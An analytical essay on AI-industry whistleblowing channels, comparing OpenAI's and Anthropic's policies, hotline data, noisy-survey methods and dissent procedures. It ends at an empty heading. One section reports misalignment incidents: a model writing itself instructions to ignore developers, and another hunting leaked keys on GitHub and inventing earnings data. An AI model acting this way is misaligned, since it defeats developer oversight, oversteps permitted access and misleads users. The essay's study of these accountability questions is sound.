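OpenAI's main argument for raising safety concerns internally is that judging them takes a lot of background knowledge. In its Raising Concerns Policy, which took its current form on 12 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) therefore tells staff that ordinary discussions during research and launches are often the best place to raise them. The argument is fair, since a colleague may be able to open the test logs the same afternoon, while a regulator would first have to find out which logs to ask for.

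The other argument is secrecy. When OpenAI (2026) published the policy, it distinguished raising concerns from revealing trade secrets, which its confidentiality agreements forbid current and former employees to disclose. It cited the technology's implications for US national security and made an exception for legally protected disclosures. This argument is strongest for a report that explains exactly how a model helps someone build a weapon, since publishing the report could cause the harm it warns about, and much weaker for a complaint that managers rushed a test.

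Most whistleblowers try their employer first. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), this was true of 75% of successful cases at the SEC, the US securities regulator, in 2021. But 95% of the retaliation cases the SEC had documented involved people who had first reported internally.

Much of that 95% reflects how many people report internally. Suppose 1,000 people blow the whistle, 750 of them internally first, and 100 suffer retaliation. If 95 of the 100 are internal reporters, the rate is 12.7% for internal reporters (95 in 750) and 2% for everyone else (5 in 250). Internal reporters would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation, though this is rough because the 75% and 95% behind it describe different groups. Employers also often don't know who went to the SEC, so the numbers are stronger evidence against reporting internally under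 one's own name than against using an anonymous line.

### One concern on OpenAI's Integrity Line

Suppose Leila tests models at OpenAI. She believes her team cut short a test of a new model's hacking ability to keep the launch on schedule. She said so in a meeting, and her manager disagreed.

OpenAI staff can report concerns anonymously, in writing or by voice, at any hour through the Integrity Line, which the company opened in April 2024. OpenAI tells staff that it cannot access metadata that would identify an anonymous reporter. The Compliance team, which runs the line, can send the reporter questions through it without learning who they are.

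Her report then follows one of two routes:

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Breaches of law or company policy, including intentional breaches of AI safety policy | A good-faith worry that a model or product could cause harm |
| Who handles it | Usually Compliance, Employee Relations or a security team, often with HR | Compliance, with experts on the subject |
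| What they try to find out | Whether someone broke a law or policy | Whether the right people decided with enough information |
| Timetable | Acknowledgement within 2 business days if possible, and normally an update within 30 days | A message when the review ends |
| Board committee that may hear of it | Audit Committee | Safety and Security Committee |

The Audit Committee may hear of a misconduct report if the allegation is serious, but OpenAI does not say how serious it has to be.

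Leila's report could count as either a safety concern or misconduct. OpenAI gives non-compliance with its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, as an example of a safety concern, but it counts an intentional breach of an AI safety policy as misconduct. Leila may know that the test ended early without knowing whether anyone meant to break a rule. Whether she gets an investigation could depend on evidence of intent, such as an email in which her manager admitted breaking the rule on purpose.

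OpenAI says the review on the safety route is not a formal investigation. Compliance may conclude that the right people are already dealing with the decision, or may pass the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group (which assesses planned launches), or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

This separate route is reasonable because safety researchers often disagree about whether a test is good enough, and formally investigating every disagreement would put colleagues under suspicion for honest judgements. But the review mainly examines how the decision was made. It could find that the proper people had all the information and still leave a dangerous decision in place.

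OpenAI forbids retaliation against anyone who reports something they reasonably believe is wrong, so Leila should still be protected if she makes an honest mistake. She can also go to a regulator, Congress or California's attorney general without telling the company. However, OpenAI's definition of retaliation leaves out "honest feedback or performance management", and a resentful manager could disguise retaliation as either. If she went to the press, a colleague could report her through the Integrity Line, because OpenAI lists media leaks as misconduct. An appendix for EU staff describes limited circumstances in which the law may protect them if they go public.

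*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (27 January 2026), by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), called OpenAI's new 13-page policy the most comprehensive from any frontier developer. AIWI had made 13 recommendations about the three-page version from 2024. It found that the new policy addressed eight of them at least partly, though OpenAI said it had started the revision before it received them. AIWI welcomed the new deadlines, but OpenAI sets them only for misconduct. AIWI also found no appeals process, no sign that employees could enforce the policy's promises in court beyond their existing legal rights, and no mention of some steps that California requires, such as monthly updates.

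### Reporting what a model did

In September 2026, OpenAI added a procedure for reporting what its models do. It had promised one when it confirmed its role in an incident in which AI agents filled a German wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters report that the company's leaders had known about the incident for weeks and said nothing.

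OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published on 16 September, sets out how the company will track, investigate and disclose misalignment, meaning model behaviour that departs from what its developers intended. OpenAI released six reports of misalignment alongside the framework. In one case, an unreleased model had written instructions to itself in its own summaries to ignore developers' messages. In another, a model looked for leaked access keys on GitHub and then invented earnings data it could not find.

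Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe the procedure:

1. Any employee may flag a suspected case.
2. Safety and alignment teams review it and put it on one of three tracks.
3. OpenAI publishes a case that is "ready for disclosure" within six business days, and one that needs a minor investigation within 12. Larger investigations, usually complex cases involving other organisations, take longer.
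4. An employee who wants a case disclosed but loses the argument can take it to senior leadership.

A big advantage of this procedure over the Integrity Line is that it can end in a public document. An employee who flagged a case can compare the published account with what they saw, and outside researchers can study it. Flagging a case is probably also less risky than accusing a manager, because the report is about a model.

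But outsiders can't see the cases that OpenAI decides not to publish. Employees can appeal no higher than senior leaders, who had kept quiet about the wiki, if Reuters was right. The incidents that outsiders most need to hear about, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, will often involve other organisations and so go on the slowest track. Legal and security obligations can also delay the details.

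The deadlines don't help when nobody has noticed an incident. According to Fried and Sabin, the earliest of the six incidents happened in October, about 11 months before OpenAI disclosed it. OpenAI said it had observed all six behaviours in the previous six months, so it may not have discovered the October incident until spring or later. The whole procedure is also voluntary. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the industry had no common framework with explicit disclosure standards.

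### What the other developers have published

In July 2025, AIWI launched a campaign called Publish Your Policies, which gained more than 35 signatories, including former AI company employees and academics. AIWI's *AI Companies* asks developers to publish first their whistleblowing policies and then evidence of how well their systems work. It argues that the companies' case for secrecy does not apply to the policies because they contain no trade secrets. OpenAI had already published its policy in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit contracts.

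Anthropic published part of its whistleblowing policy in December 2025. AIWI called it the first developer to publish without pressure from regulators or a scandal. That seems generous, because California had passed SB 53 three months earlier. The published part covers only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's rules for managing severe risks from its models. Anthropic handled other misconduct under policies it had not made public.

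An Anthropic employee can report a suspected breach anonymously through a platform run by NAVEX, a hotline company. The report goes to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who in December 2025 was Jared Kaplan, or to Anthropic's president if it concerns the officer's behaviour. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists two other channels for safety concerns: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of the company's services and a general forum for suggesting improvements.

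The usefulness of Anthropic's anonymous channel depends on the policy behind it. An employee can report a breach if the company promises to pause development at a certain level of danger and then carries on, but not if it removes the promise first. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) urged Anthropic to reverse a "walk-back on pause commitments" in the third version of its policy. OpenAI's definition of a safety concern is broader, covering any good-faith worry about harm.

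Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published full whistleblowing policies when AIWI checked in January 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) found only fragments of policies from Google DeepMind and Meta. Alphabet's code of conduct covers Google DeepMind's employees. Meta's code refers to a whistleblowing policy, and the company runs an integrity line. AIWI also cites a study that ranked Google's whistleblowing system in the bottom three among more than 70 companies in the Netherlands.

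Max Tegmark, the institute's president, was more positive about Google. He told Fortune (2025) in December that Google's openness about its whistleblower policy was an example of progress. Both views could be right if Google told the institute more in its survey answers than it told the public.

### How the policies score

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, scored individual protections out of 10 in its *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (November 2025). The last row below comes from AIWI's summary of the same edition.

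| Protection | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting breaches of the company's own safety commitments | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Reporting AI risks to government AI safety bodies | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Reporting deception of evaluators, regulators or the public | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Stopping non-disparagement agreements from blocking safety reports | 10 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

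A zero can mean that a company has no such protection or that it has not told anyone about it. Meta did not answer the institute's survey for this edition. It did for the next one, in July 2026, and the institute called its policy-quality scores "reasonable". Meta's policy may have improved, or the institute may have seen more of it. The institute still criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent in other ways, which matters more to an employee than a well-worded policy. OpenAI's scores in this edition are out of date because it replaced its policy two months later.

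The July 2026 index gives Anthropic a B for governance and accountability, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. Three of the four indicators in this category concern whistleblowing. The fourth is company structure, and each of the seven reviewers chose their own weights, so the grades don't measure whistleblowing alone. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, before OpenAI published its misalignment framework.

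AIWI and the institute are not fully independent of each other, so agreement between them is weaker evidence. AIWI used the institute's data when it assessed OpenAI's 2024 policy, and Stuart Russell, who supports AIWI's campaign, sits on the institute's panel.

### Do insiders know and trust these lines?

AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier developers and concluded that a large share did not know about or understand their company's internal reporting system. In its anonymous survey, one respondent expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination" for using official channels. Another felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. At least one former insider said that managers automatically found out when someone took training on internal whistleblowing.

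AIWI does not say how many interviewees these findings are based on or how it recruited them. People who have had a bad experience may be more willing to talk to a whistleblower organisation, so the interviews show that some insiders distrust internal reporting lines, but not how many do.

A newer survey could give a better answer. AIWI developed it with Coventry University, whose ethics board approved it, and opened it to employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover what concerns employees have, what stops them from speaking up and which channels they would use. AIWI plans to publish a report.

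The survey has the same verification problem as an anonymous open letter. AIWI says it will recruit in ways that give some indication of who is responding, ask trivial questions that only an insider could answer, and remove contradictory responses. It advertises "no metadata collection", but says on the same page that it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. It may mean only that it collects nothing identifying, but a cautious employee could reasonably decide not to respond. If the most frightened employees do so, the survey will overstate how much employees trust these reporting lines.

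### Why an anonymous author may be easy to find

An OpenAI employee who reports a safety concern anonymously through the company's Integrity Line may still be identifiable. OpenAI asks staff to escalate safety concerns that discussion has failed to resolve, so the employee has probably already argued the point under their own name. If only two of the six people at a meeting objected, their manager has two obvious suspects.

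Compliance staff probably can't judge a hacking test without consulting experts, and in such a small field those experts may be Leila's teammates or her manager. OpenAI promises to check for conflicts of interest before it assigns a misconduct report, but it makes no such promise for safety concerns. Leila could better hide her identity by leaving out details, but OpenAI warns that it may be unable to investigate a vague report of misconduct.

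OpenAI's promise about metadata covers only the Integrity Line, not the laptop an employee uses to reach it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company monitors internal activity for anything unusual, to catch insider threats early, and keeps detailed logs of access to unreleased models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The company has good reason to do this, because someone who stole a dangerous model could do great harm. But similar records could show who opened a set of test results the day before a report about them arrived.

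Leila can avoid some of this by using her own phone and home internet connection. OpenAI's line has a public web address, and Anthropic's reporting page also works from a personal device, even after someone has left the company. OpenAI's policy includes an internal shortcut to the line, but the shortcut probably works only on the company's network and could leave a record there. A personal phone won't help if she first copies documents from her work computer, and OpenAI treats taking internal information out of its systems as misconduct unless the law protects doing so.

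### Whom the investigators answer to

The people who handle these reports work for the company. In a misconduct case at OpenAI, the investigator discusses the findings with departments such as HR and then agrees on the outcome with the appropriate manager. Company lawyers had more control under the old system, and AIWI thought the Compliance team's larger role was an improvement because a company lawyer's duty is to the company. But AIWI could not tell how independent Compliance is of the legal department, HR and senior executives.

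Anthropic's arrangement has a similar weakness. The Responsible Scaling Officer understands the safety policy better than an outside investigator would, but a breach may reflect badly on the officer's own work. The president takes over only if the report is about the officer's behaviour.

A report may not change a company's decision even if it convinces the right people. If Leila's concern reached OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and its members agreed with her, the company's leaders could still overrule them. The Future of Life Institute recommended in July 2026 that OpenAI remove the leaders' power to overrule the group.

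The companies could answer some of these doubts by publishing how many reports they receive, how many reporters stay anonymous and how many leave the company afterwards. AIWI cites a 2024 study in which 54% of 70 Dutch companies published statistics on whistleblowing cases. No frontier developer was regularly publishing such statistics by December 2025. Anthropic had come closest. It had committed to internal and external reviews of its system and had informally given METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, some information about how the system was used.

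## What hotline records and experiments show about anonymous reports

Few figures are available from AI developers, so the best evidence on anonymous reports comes from other industries. The largest collection belongs to NAVEX, which runs Anthropic's reporting platform. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. These organisations employ about 77 million people, many of them in retail, health care and finance.

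NAVEX sells hotlines, so it has a reason to present anonymous reports as useful. It also leaves out organisations that received fewer than ten reports in the year, and these may include some where staff are most afraid to speak.

### How many reports are anonymous

At the median organisation, 55% of reports in 2025 were anonymous, down from more than 60% in the early 2010s. Safecall (2026), another hotline operator, gives a figure of 56%.

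Only about 28% of all reports are anonymous, an estimate that combines NAVEX's figures for the anonymous share and frequency of each of 24 types of report. The median across organisations overstates how many people hide their names when they raise a concern, because it gives a small firm as much weight as one with 100,000 employees, and large organisations generally have lower anonymous shares. Some organisations log conversations and emails in the same system, and at the median organisation only 3% of these reports are anonymous, compared with 50% of reports by phone and 71% of those through a web form.

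The share also depends heavily on the subject. People withheld their names in 43% of reports about uncivil behaviour at work, but in only 7% of reports of an imminent threat to people, animals or property. Someone who sees an immediate danger may care more about a quick response than about staying anonymous, or may expect colleagues to agree that speaking up was right. An AI researcher who thinks a model is dangerous often can't expect colleagues to agree.

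### How often investigators confirm them

The substantiation rate is the share of investigated reports that investigators find at least partly correct. In 2025 the median rate was 50% for named reports and 34% for anonymous ones, and both figures have hardly changed since 2023. Anonymous reports are therefore substantiated far too often for a company to ignore them.

The real gap is probably wider, because NAVEX excludes reports that investigators closed for lack of information. Suppose a company receives 100 named and 100 anonymous reports, and 10 of the named and 30 of the anonymous ones are too vague to resolve. At NAVEX's rates, investigators would confirm 45 of the 100 named reports but only about 24 of the 100 anonymous ones.

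Part of the gap comes from what people report anonymously. Discrimination is hard to prove (32% of reports are substantiated) and often reported anonymously (40%), while 74% of data privacy reports are substantiated and 8% are anonymous. If named and anonymous reports of each type were equally likely to be substantiated, the gap would be roughly 5 percentage points instead of 16, based on NAVEX's figures for the 24 types.

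Unanswered questions may explain much of the rest. An investigator can telephone a named reporter, but an anonymous one has to log back in to see any messages. At the median organisation, the reporter returned at least once in only 31% of anonymous cases. That was the highest figure in five years, but most anonymous reporters still never saw a follow-up question. An anonymous report from an insider who keeps checking for replies is probably much more useful than these averages suggest.

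A substantiation rate also measures what the employer decided, which may differ from what happened. Investigators confirmed 16% of retaliation reports, the lowest rate of any report type. Some of those reports were surely mistaken, but retaliation is hard to prove, and the company is judging its own managers.

### Do more reports mean a worse company?

If AI developers did publish their numbers, a company with 50 reports would not necessarily have more problems than one with five. The accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch found evidence against treating more reports as a sign of more problems. Their 2020 paper, *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 publicly traded US firms. The data covered about 15 years and came from NAVEX, according to JD Supra.

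Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing* summarizes a comparison of how actively firms used their reporting systems with what happened to them later. An increase of one standard deviation in use, a fairly large difference between firms, was associated with 3.8% fewer pending lawsuits the next year and 9.1% less in total settlements. The association was stronger over three years. Heavier use was also associated with fewer and smaller government fines, according to Internal Auditor.

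In *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, Stubben and Welch (2018) interpret a high volume of reports as a sign that management is trying to deal with problems early. This is plausible because a manager who hears about harassment early may be able to stop it before the victim sues.

But the study can't show that the reports prevented lawsuits. Nobody assigned firms at random to have busy hotlines, and the firms with quiet ones were more likely to be growing rapidly, to have weak governance and internal controls, and to show signs of manipulating their earnings. Such firms would probably face more lawsuits however many reports their hotlines received, so firms with busy hotlines could have fewer lawsuits even if no report prevented one.

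The study is still good evidence that a low count of reports is not reassuring. If an AI developer received no safety reports all year, its staff may have had nothing to report or may not have trusted the hotline.

### A retracted experiment on whether recipients believe anonymous reports

Hotline records can't easily show whether recipients treat a report differently because it is anonymous, since anonymous and named reports also differ in content. An experiment can keep the content the same and change only whether the source is named.

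*Effects of Anonymous Whistle‐Blowing and Perceived Reputation Threats* (Hunton and Rose, 2011) describes an experiment in which 83 experienced members of company audit committees judged how credible an allegation of false financial reporting was and decided how much to spend investigating it. The allegation came through an anonymous or a named channel, and it posed a high or low threat to the member's own reputation. The paper suggests that an anonymous allegation might be less effective than one from a known source.

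That finding is unreliable. The journal retracted the paper in 2015, as Retraction Watch's *Former accounting prof adds his 32nd retraction* (2015) explains. James Hunton, who produced the data, did not provide evidence that they were valid. His former university had already found compelling evidence that he fabricated data in two other studies without his co-authors' knowledge. His co-author Jacob Rose asked for the retraction after reading the university's report. The publisher had promoted the paper to the press in 2010, so readers may still come across its conclusion without learning that it was retracted.

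The retraction doesn't show that recipients treat anonymous reports fairly either. Good evidence on how hotlines work in practice is scarce. Soltes (2020) introduced his field study, *Paper Versus Practice*, by noting that little was known about how hotlines respond to actual allegations.

Investigators who distrust anonymous reports may put less work into them and confirm fewer, which could explain part of the gap in NAVEX's substantiation rates between anonymous and named reports. The lower rate would then seem to justify their distrust. Nobody can tell from the rates alone how much of the gap comes from weaker reports and how much from weaker investigations.

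### When acting on a report exposes its author

A recipient who acts on a report can expose the person who made it, even while keeping their name secret. Suppose Priya is the only tester who saw her manager cut a safety test short. She tells the compliance team, which examines the test without mentioning her. If the team examines tests only after a complaint, the manager can work out that Priya complained, because no other tester saw what happened.

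In *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2018), the economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel model a manager who can threaten in advance to punish a worker if the organisation intervenes. If the threat works, nobody reports and the manager never has to carry it out. An organisation that responds too readily to reports can therefore end up receiving none.

Their remedy is to make the organisation's response partly random. If compliance also examines some tests that nobody has complained about, an examination no longer proves that Priya spoke. The manager can still punish her, but will sometimes punish someone who said nothing. Staying silent becomes less attractive because it no longer keeps a worker entirely safe from punishment.

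The same idea works in a survey. Suppose a company asks 1,000 employees whether a manager has mistreated them, and 50 of them (5%) have a true complaint. The software records every "yes" as "yes", but changes each "no" to "yes" with a probability of 0.2. If everyone answers truthfully, the expected results are:

| True answer | Employees | Recorded as yes | Recorded as no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 50 | 50 | 0 |
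| No | 950 | 190 | 760 |
| Total | 1,000 | 240 | 760 |

Of the records, 240 (24%) are marked "yes", but only 50 of these, or about 21%, are true complaints. A manager who got hold of the file and saw "yes" beside Priya's name would probably be wrong to conclude that she had complained.

The company can still work out the true share. If nobody had a complaint, 20% of the records would say yes. The extra 4 percentage points come from true complaints, but they understate the number, because the software would have changed a fifth of those answers to "yes" anyway. Dividing by the remaining four-fifths corrects for this:

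(0.24 − 0.20) ÷ (1 − 0.20) = 0.05

The company learns that about 5% of its staff have a complaint, without learning which 5%.

The protection is weaker where complaints are common. If half the staff had a true complaint, 60% of records would be marked yes, and five in six of those would be true. The company could add more noise, but then it would learn less from each answer.

### Why the computer has to add the noise

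In 1965, the statistician Stanley Warner proposed an earlier version in which respondents add the noise themselves. In one form, each person secretly rolls a die, says "yes" on a 1 or 2 regardless of the truth, and answers honestly otherwise.

A frightened employee who rolls a 1 can still say "no". If many people do this, most of the remaining yeses are real complaints, so saying "yes" is dangerous again. *Secure Survey Design in Organizations* (Chassang and Zehnder, 2024) shows that in theory this method works no better than asking directly when people fear retaliation. In the paper's laboratory experiments, automatic noise, called "hard garbling", did better than direct questions.

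Automatic noise also makes the estimate more precise if the software controls how many answers it assigns to "yes". In the example with 1,000 employees, changing each answer independently at random gives a typical error of about 15 people on the estimate of 50. If the software instead picks exactly 200 people in advance and records "yes" for them whatever they answer, the typical error falls to three to four people.

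But fixing the number can expose people who complained. If the software always picks two people in a team of ten to record as yeses, and a leaked file shows three yeses, at least one person must have complained.

### The test in Bangladeshi garment factories

*Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of hard garbling at two plants of a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. Interviewers telephoned 2,245 workers outside working hours and asked whether their supervisor had threatened, physically harassed or sexually harassed them in the past year. The researchers interviewed 63% of the workers they tried to recruit and could not contact most of the others by phone.

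The researchers assigned workers at random to direct questions or to hard garbling, which set two in every ten answers to "yes" in advance. The interviewers explained that the system would always record a "yes" as a "yes" but would sometimes record a "no" as a "yes", so nobody who complained would be the only one with a recorded "yes". They also tested whether it helped to chat with workers first or to avoid asking for their team and supervisor's name.

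The first column below covers workers who received direct questions and neither of the other measures. The second column gives the estimated effect of hard garbling, after removing the noise.

| Type of harassment | Reported under standard questions | Increase with hard garbling | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 points | 45% |
| Physical | 1.5% | 4.4 points | 290% |
| Sexual | 1.8% | 4.8 points | 271% |

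The relative increases for physical and sexual harassment are so large partly because few workers reported either when asked directly. The increases in percentage points are similar for all three types, and each has a margin of error of roughly 2 to 3 points. Even at the low end of those margins, reports of physical or sexual harassment would have more than doubled.

Neither friendly conversation nor leaving out the team and supervisor had a clear effect on its own, though there were signs that both helped when combined with hard garbling. The result for team names is a little surprising, since naming a team could have helped identify a worker. The workers may have assumed that an interviewer who had their phone number could find out their team anyway.

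Workers had reported much less harassment through the factories' own channels. Some of those who told interviewers about harassment when asked directly said they had also reported it at work. From their answers, Boudreau and colleagues estimate that management would have known of physical harassment affecting about 1% of workers, compared with 5.7% in the garbled survey.

### Were the extra reports true?

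The researchers could not observe the harassment, so they could not check the extra reports directly. Workers who wanted a supervisor's job might have made false accusations because the noise protected them. If so, the effect should have been larger among workers with at least eight years of schooling, which the factories usually required for promotion, but it was not consistently larger. The stigma of reporting sexual harassment also makes widespread lying unlikely.

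Some workers may have misunderstood the method, since nearly 9% got at least one question about it wrong. Even when the researchers counted all of those workers' harassment answers as "no", hard garbling raised reporting by 3.6 to 3.8 points.

It's harder to tell whether workers were responding to the noise or to being told the system was safe. The interviewers also asked everyone directly whether their supervisor had obstructed a request for leave, and workers in the garbling group were no more likely to say yes. This suggests they had not just become more trusting in general. But Boudreau and colleagues accept that they can't settle this, and suggest an experiment that keeps the same reassuring words but sets only one answer in 100 to "yes".

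A larger trial may help. *Hard garbling methods for monitoring harassment at scale* (Boudreau, 2026) describes a plan to survey 5,377 workers at three to five factories and compare different amounts of noise.

The researchers conclude that victims were isolated, but many of these victims may have had teammates with the same experience who weren't surveyed. The researchers estimate that 40% of teams had at least one worker who reported sexual harassment, and that only 8% of those teams had a second. They infer that a company would miss most cases if it waited for two victims to come forward. But the estimates cover an average of only seven surveyed workers per team, and the average team had 53 members. If 7.7% of workers were victims, as the garbled survey suggests, a team of that size would have about four victims.

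### What carries over to AI developers

Most hotline reports concern personnel matters and known rules. Nearly half of the reports in NAVEX's data are about workplace conduct, such as discrimination or bullying. The category closest to a warning about a dangerous model is "product quality and safety", which makes up 0.7% of reports. Investigators confirmed 69% of those, but they could often compare the product with an industry standard.

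A frontier risk report often rests on a technical judgement that can't be checked against such a standard. If a tester complains that a model's hacking evaluation was too short, an investigator might mark the report "unsubstantiated" because nobody broke a rule, even if the model proved dangerous a year later. The 34% rate is therefore a poor guide to how often anonymous warnings about AI are right, though it is more useful for an AI company's ordinary misconduct cases, such as a manager falsifying a test record.

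The low rate of follow-up would probably be a bigger problem at an AI developer. An investigator can sometimes check a report of a false expense claim using only the first message, but a technical concern usually takes several rounds of questions about details such as which version of the model the tester used and what tools the model had.

Adding random noise to survey answers suits some questions at AI companies well. A developer, or a survey group its staff trust, could ask 3,000 employees whether anyone had pressed them to shorten or soften a safety test in the past year. If the true figure rose from 2% to 10%, directors would have a strong reason to investigate, without any employee having to file a report. Staff would need to trust whoever ran the software to add the noise and discard the real answers. In the Bangladesh survey, the interviewer still heard each worker's reply.

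It is much less suitable for reporting a single alarming fact. In a team of five, one or two false yeses can make a real one hard to detect. A "yes" also gives investigators no details they could use to check the warning. The company could hide real warnings among invented ones, but its investigators would waste time on the invented ones.

The organisation's response also has to be fair to people who did nothing wrong. VoxDev's *Providing plausible deniability empowers workers to report harassment* (2023) suggests training or a more thorough annual review for a manager named in a noisy report, and says that dismissal would need further investigation. For a safety test, the natural equivalent is to rerun the test.

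Repeating safety tests at random could protect someone like Priya even without a survey. Suppose a developer repeats ten of its 50 tests each year at random, and anonymous reports prompt two more repeats. A manager who learns only that the company is repeating their test should put the chance that someone complained at about one in six. The ten random repeats would take money and computing time, but they could also catch errors that nobody had noticed. Investigators would have to repeat the whole test, because going straight to the detail that only Priya knew would expose her.

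## Ombudspersons and formal dissent procedures

An employee who isn't sure how serious a problem is may want to talk it over before filing a report. Some large organisations employ an ombudsperson for this, an impartial officer outside the chain of command who hears concerns confidentially. Some US government agencies also have a formal dissent procedure, in which an employee disputes a decision and a senior official has to reply. This procedure is more likely to get an answer than going to an ombudsperson, but it is worse at keeping the employee's name secret.

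### What an ombudsperson does

The International Ombuds Association's *Comparison Table for IOA Standards of Practice* (2022) lists four principles for the profession: independence, impartiality, informality and confidentiality. The association wants the office to report to the organisation's top leadership, and the officer to hold no other post that could compromise their independence. An impartial officer takes neither the employee's side nor the company's.

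The ethics code of the International Ombudsman Association, as it was formerly called, allows an ombudsperson to disclose a conversation only with permission or if there appears to be an imminent risk of serious harm. An ombudsperson works informally, helping people deal with a problem without formally investigating it or ruling on it.

Suppose that Leila, the tester who thinks her team cut short a hacking test, works at a company with such an office. Her case might go like this:

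1. She describes the problem in private, and the ombudsperson does not open a formal case.
2. They discuss her options, such as another talk with her manager, the company hotline or a regulator.
3. If she agrees, the ombudsperson asks the head of research how the company decides that a test is complete, without mentioning her.
4. If other testers have brought similar complaints, the ombudsperson tells the company's leaders that there seems to be a pattern.

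The fourth step is probably the most valuable, because leaders can learn that several testers are worried without any tester filing a report. The third step is riskier, because the question alone may reveal who she is.

The ombudsperson cannot order anyone to rerun the test, delay the launch or even reply. Leila can't insist on action either, since the older standards of the International Ombudsman Association give the ombudsperson "sole discretion over whether or how to act". An ombudsperson who mainly knows about workplace disputes would also struggle to judge a hacking test. That could matter a great deal if the launch were a week away and the ombudsperson had to decide whether the launch posed an imminent risk of serious harm.

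### Why telling an ombudsperson may not count as telling the company

An employer legally has "notice" of a problem once someone who can receive complaints on its behalf learns of it, and the employer may then have a duty to act. An ombudsperson usually can't receive notice. The University of California, for example, does not authorize its ombuds offices to receive notice for the university, conduct formal investigations, or adjudicate.

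Without this limit, a private conversation could give the company notice, the company might have to investigate, and the ombudsperson could no longer promise to keep the conversation secret. But if the company dismissed Leila a month later, she might be unable to show that any manager had known about her concern. An employee who wants a record has to report the concern somewhere else as well.

A court order may also override the promise of secrecy. The American Bar Association urged states in February 2026 to pass a model law on ombuds offices, according to the International Ombuds Association.

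### Three procedures that require a reply

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the space agency NASA and the State Department all let staff dispute a decision formally:

| | NRC: Differing Professional Opinion | NASA: Formal Dissent | State Department: Dissent Channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Employees and contractors | Any individual or organisation, whatever their seniority | Employees who are US citizens, but not contractors |
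| Who must answer | An office director or regional administrator | Successive levels of management, up to the head of NASA | The Secretary of State's Policy Planning Staff |
| By when | A target of 135 business days until March 2026, now 11–21 | No fixed limit | Acknowledgement in 2 working days, and normally a full reply in 30–60 |

The NRC's deadline for a full reply is a target that managers can extend, and the State Department's deadline applies only "normally" under its rules.

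### How the nuclear regulator handles a dissent

The NRC created its process in 1980, a year after the meltdown at the Three Mile Island power plant. The NRC (2023) set out the steps in its staff rules:

1. The employee discusses the disagreement with managers. If that fails, the employee files a form explaining the agency's position, their own, and what could happen if the agency is wrong.
2. A programme manager screens the form and may try to settle the matter informally.
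3. A panel of experts who did not work on the disputed decision reviews it.
4. The office director or regional administrator reads the panel's report, decides, and gives the employee the reasons.
5. An employee who still disagrees can appeal to the NRC's executive director. Contractors can't appeal.

The employee can suggest panel members, but only one of them gets a seat. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making* points out that a panel has at least three members, so people sympathetic to the dissenter won't form a majority. This is fair if the other members are neutral, but they work for the agency whose decision is in dispute.

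Panels sometimes side with the dissenter. The NRC's *Columbia Generating Station White Finding DPO Panel Report* (2018) covers a dispute over the agency's response to a nuclear plant's mistakes in packing and shipping radioactive waste. The panel "could not understand the rationale" for accepting one of the plant's reviews, and substantiated that part of the complaint.

*Stifling Dissent*, a 2020 review of six agencies by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), also contains evidence of changed decisions. In 2019, an employee lost a dispute about reactor fuel, appealed, and persuaded the NRC to clarify its policies, and the executive director thanked him in writing.

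The NRC does not accept anonymous dissents through this process because the panel needs to question the author, but a manager can file the form for an employee and pass messages back and forth. This makes the report confidential, in the sense used for other channels. The NRC warns that it may not always be able to protect the employee's identity, since the public can request agency records.

### What happens to the people who use it

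NRC rules forbid retaliation, but dissenters don't seem to feel protected. POGO cites a 2016 survey in which every respondent who had used the process reported negative consequences, such as exclusion from meetings. In a 2013 survey, 75% of those who had used a related procedure for draft decisions said they had received a worse performance rating because of it.

These surveys measure what people believed, and few people took part. Between 2010 and 2018 the NRC received only about three Differing Professional Opinions a year. Still, one regional director who had filed a dissent wrote that senior executives called these filings "nuclear bombs", which would give employees who heard it good reason to expect trouble if they filed.

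The process has also been slow. Most cases between 2005 and 2013 took 200 to 300 days. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) reports that the NRC now aims to finish in 11 to 21 business days. The agency will rank dissents by their importance for safety, refuse to repeat earlier reviews and free panel members from other work.

The NRC's executive director says reviews will be just as thorough. The agency had tested the new approach on only two cases, which took 7.5 business days on average. Both were about draft decisions, so they are weak evidence about harder disputes over settled policy.

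Nuclear News also reports that staff use the two procedures about ten times a year or less, compared with about 18 times a year between 2010 and 2018. The fall could mean that managers now settle more disagreements informally, or that staff are more reluctant to dissent.

### NASA after the Columbia accident

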